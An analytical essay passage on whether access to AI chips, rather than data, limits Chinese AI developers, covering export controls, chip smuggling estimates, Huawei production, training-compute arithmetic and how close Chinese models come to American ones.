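If Scharre is right that chips are China's most serious weakness, the binding constraint on Chinese developers is compute and not data.

### Chips, data and oil

Compute resembles oil more closely than data does. Any number of developers can train on copies of the same web pages, but a chip training one company's model is unavailable to everyone else. A government can stop a shipment of chips far more easily than it can stop people copying text. Chips are also more fungible than data, since the same processor can train a chatbot, a face recognition system or an AI fighter pilot. An earlier Foreign Affairs article called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations."

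Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023 that 90 per cent of them came from Taiwan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China made none of the most advanced chips and imported over $400 billion worth of foreign chips a year. That figure includes chips for products such as phones and cars, so it reflects China's general dependence on foreign chips rather than how much it needs for AI.

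The comparison with oil is imperfect because a chip works for years, while oil is gone once burned. An embargo therefore slows the growth of a country's compute without removing what it already has. Chips from different makers are also hard to use together. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, point out that developers cannot simply combine processors from several Chinese companies to train one model, because their software and number formats differ.

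Scharre said that models like ChatGPT needed thousands of chips running for weeks, and that without that hardware China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability." He thought the restrictions on chipmaking equipment were almost more important than those on chips, because they would keep China from making its own chips. Still, he called it an open question whether China could eventually catch up. In the same interview he said China was often only a few months behind American breakthroughs, so he presumably expected the gap to widen as the controls took effect.

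### What more data costs in chips

Developers estimate the compute needed to train a language model with a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To predict each token, the model performs about two calculations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more calculations for each one.

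Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, a large run in 2022, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³, calculations. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, would finish in about 17 days.

Training the same model on twice as much text would take 34 days or require 2,000 chips. Developers usually enlarge the model as well to make good use of the extra text, and doubling both quadruples the computing power needed. A developer with no spare chips can therefore gain little from more data, except by choosing better passages from it.

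Recent training runs are much larger. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 35 trillion tokens. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the training took about 10²⁵ calculations, 17 times as many as the 2022 example.

### How much compute China has

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

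China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, which might add another 3 percentage points, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By any of these counts, the American lead in compute is far larger than any plausible gap in usable data.

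### Export controls and smuggling

American policy has been inconsistent. Washington tightened its 2022 controls in 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. It relaxed that restriction in July 2025. In December the Trump administration went further, announcing that it would approve sales of the much more powerful H200, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

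The latest change to the rules closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent banned chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is low, at roughly the equivalent of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, because officials fear that chips sent there end up in China.

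That fear is well founded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch's central guess is a quarter.

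Smuggling weakens the export controls, but it also shows that chips are scarce in China. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese buyers would probably not pay that if they could get enough compute legally.

### Chinese chip production

China could escape the controls by making its own chips, but it is far from making enough. Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips this year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip performs about half as many calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

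The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The equipment controls matter too, as Scharre expected. Without the most advanced printing machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

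Over a longer period, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking could cancel much of what strict controls achieve. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the lead under strict enforcement could range from 5 times, if Chinese production grows quickly, to 17 times, if it grows slowly. The lead would also be 5 times if Washington loosened its controls and Chinese production grew slowly.

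### What DeepSeek's founder reportedly said

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, appears to agree with Scharre about chips. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) describes minutes of an investor meeting at which Liang traced all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. He also said DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all the money it had just raised on compute.

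Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript circulating online. Liang was also talking to investors, so he had an incentive to describe a gap that money could help close.

A longer version of the transcript complicates the picture. In the translation that Momentum Works (2026) published, Liang says the gap is mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers are working on labelling. He expected Chinese developers to deal with the problem fairly well within a year, at a pace limited by time and not by money or chips. (Earlier in the meeting he had blamed the cost, so his account is not entirely consistent.)

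If the transcript is genuine, data still limits one of China's best developers, but the data it needs comes from skilled people rather than from a large population. Liang also said labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, especially for advanced work, which undercuts Allison's point about cheap Chinese labour.

### Chinese models a few months behind

The performance of Chinese models is the strongest evidence against Scharre's prediction. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Three months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 costs 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and finished above it in the testing platform Arena's text ranking.

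Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat the newer Claude Fable 5. K3 had therefore overtaken the best American models of a few months earlier, but not the best ones available. The gap was small enough that *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models in August 2026, while rating the G7 side dominant in semiconductors.

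Scharre's wording was too strong, because a country whose models are a few months behind can compete. But he was describing a China without the hardware, and Chinese developers have had access to a good deal of it through legal purchases, smuggling and rented data centres. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Distillation, if the accusations are true, would also partly explain how they keep up.

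LongCat is a better test of what China can do alone, because Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this plausible and estimate that the final run took about 33 days. That implies each chip averaged about 7 × 10¹³ calculations a second, roughly a sixth of the speed assumed in the 2022 example. Chinese chips can evidently support a very large training run, but they have not yet produced a leading model. LongCat is competent but well below the best.

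### Cheaper training

Chinese developers have also found ways to use less compute. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Its design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the model into many parts and sends each token through only a few. Only the active parameters count towards N in the approximation, so training took about 1/33 of the calculations it would have taken if each token had used every parameter. Kimi K3 has the same kind of design and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

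These savings reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but they don't remove the American advantage. American developers can use the same designs, and a company with ten times the compute can then train a larger model or try more ideas. Trying ideas also takes a lot of compute. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. This probably explains why China's shortage has so far delayed such models by some months rather than prevented China from building them.

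### Do the controls backfire?

Some critics think the controls will fail because they push China to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief, an online security publication, argues that the controls have promoted self-reliance and led Chinese companies to find ways to make progress with less hardware. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in innovation. Both are arguing about American policy, not replying to Scharre.

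IFP, a Washington think tank, replies that the controls on equipment prevent Huawei from making AI chips at scale, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips even if American ones were freely available. Events in 2025 support the second point. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, although the controls have surely given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. For now, the controls seem more certain to delay China's chipmaking than to backfire, since Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

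### Serving users and agents

Developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N calculations per token, a third of what training on that token takes, but the developer has to run the model for everything each user sends and receives. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use far more tokens than a short conversation. Kahl argues that American companies can absorb the cost of this computing in ways their Chinese competitors cannot easily match.

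DeepSeek's position shows how tight the limit might be. The leaked transcript mentions about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that these could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller one. They estimate demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips could therefore serve today's customers, but would leave little room for growth unless most customers used the smaller model.

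Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in running models than in training them, because running a model depends more on how fast memory supplies data. By the same estimates, about three of Huawei's newest chips match one Nvidia GB300 at running models, compared with eight to ten at training them.

Open-weight models offer another way around the shortage. An American company that downloads Kimi K3 can run it on American chips, so Moonshot can gain users without having the compute to serve them. DW (2026) describes China's many open models as a response to the chip restrictions. Developers already use some of them heavily. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, alone sends about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models. In *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (Foreign Policy, 2023),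 Scharre asked whether AI would concentrate power, as nuclear weapons did, or spread widely, as smartphones did. Models that anyone can download make it more likely that AI will spread widely, though only among people who have the chips to run them.

A developer that gives its models away may earn little from companies that run them themselves, and it normally can neither see how those companies use the models nor train on the results. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch. A shortage of chips can also leave Chinese companies short of data, because they can learn from how 1.4 billion people use AI agents only if they have enough compute to serve those users.

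### How long chips will matter

Peter McCluskey, reviewing *Four Battlegrounds* soon after it came out, expected restrictions on chip sales to matter more in three to five years, or from about 2026 to 2028, and advances in AI's basic technology to matter more after that. So far he looks right about the chip restrictions. He was less accurate in judging that China showed few signs of matching American research on the most general systems.

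His view of the later period depends on whether researchers need many chips to make such advances. Liang reportedly thinks they do not. In the Momentum Works transcript, he says that exploratory research on how models could keep learning after training uses very few chips and mostly needs ideas. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory could make the next breakthrough despite the controls.

But AI models are starting to do some of this research themselves. Rhodium Group describes a debate in Washington over what happens if models become able to build their successors without human help. It thinks this is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute to reach that point first. If models gain this ability, a country with more chips could run more of them as researchers, and compute would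 limit advances in basic technology as well.
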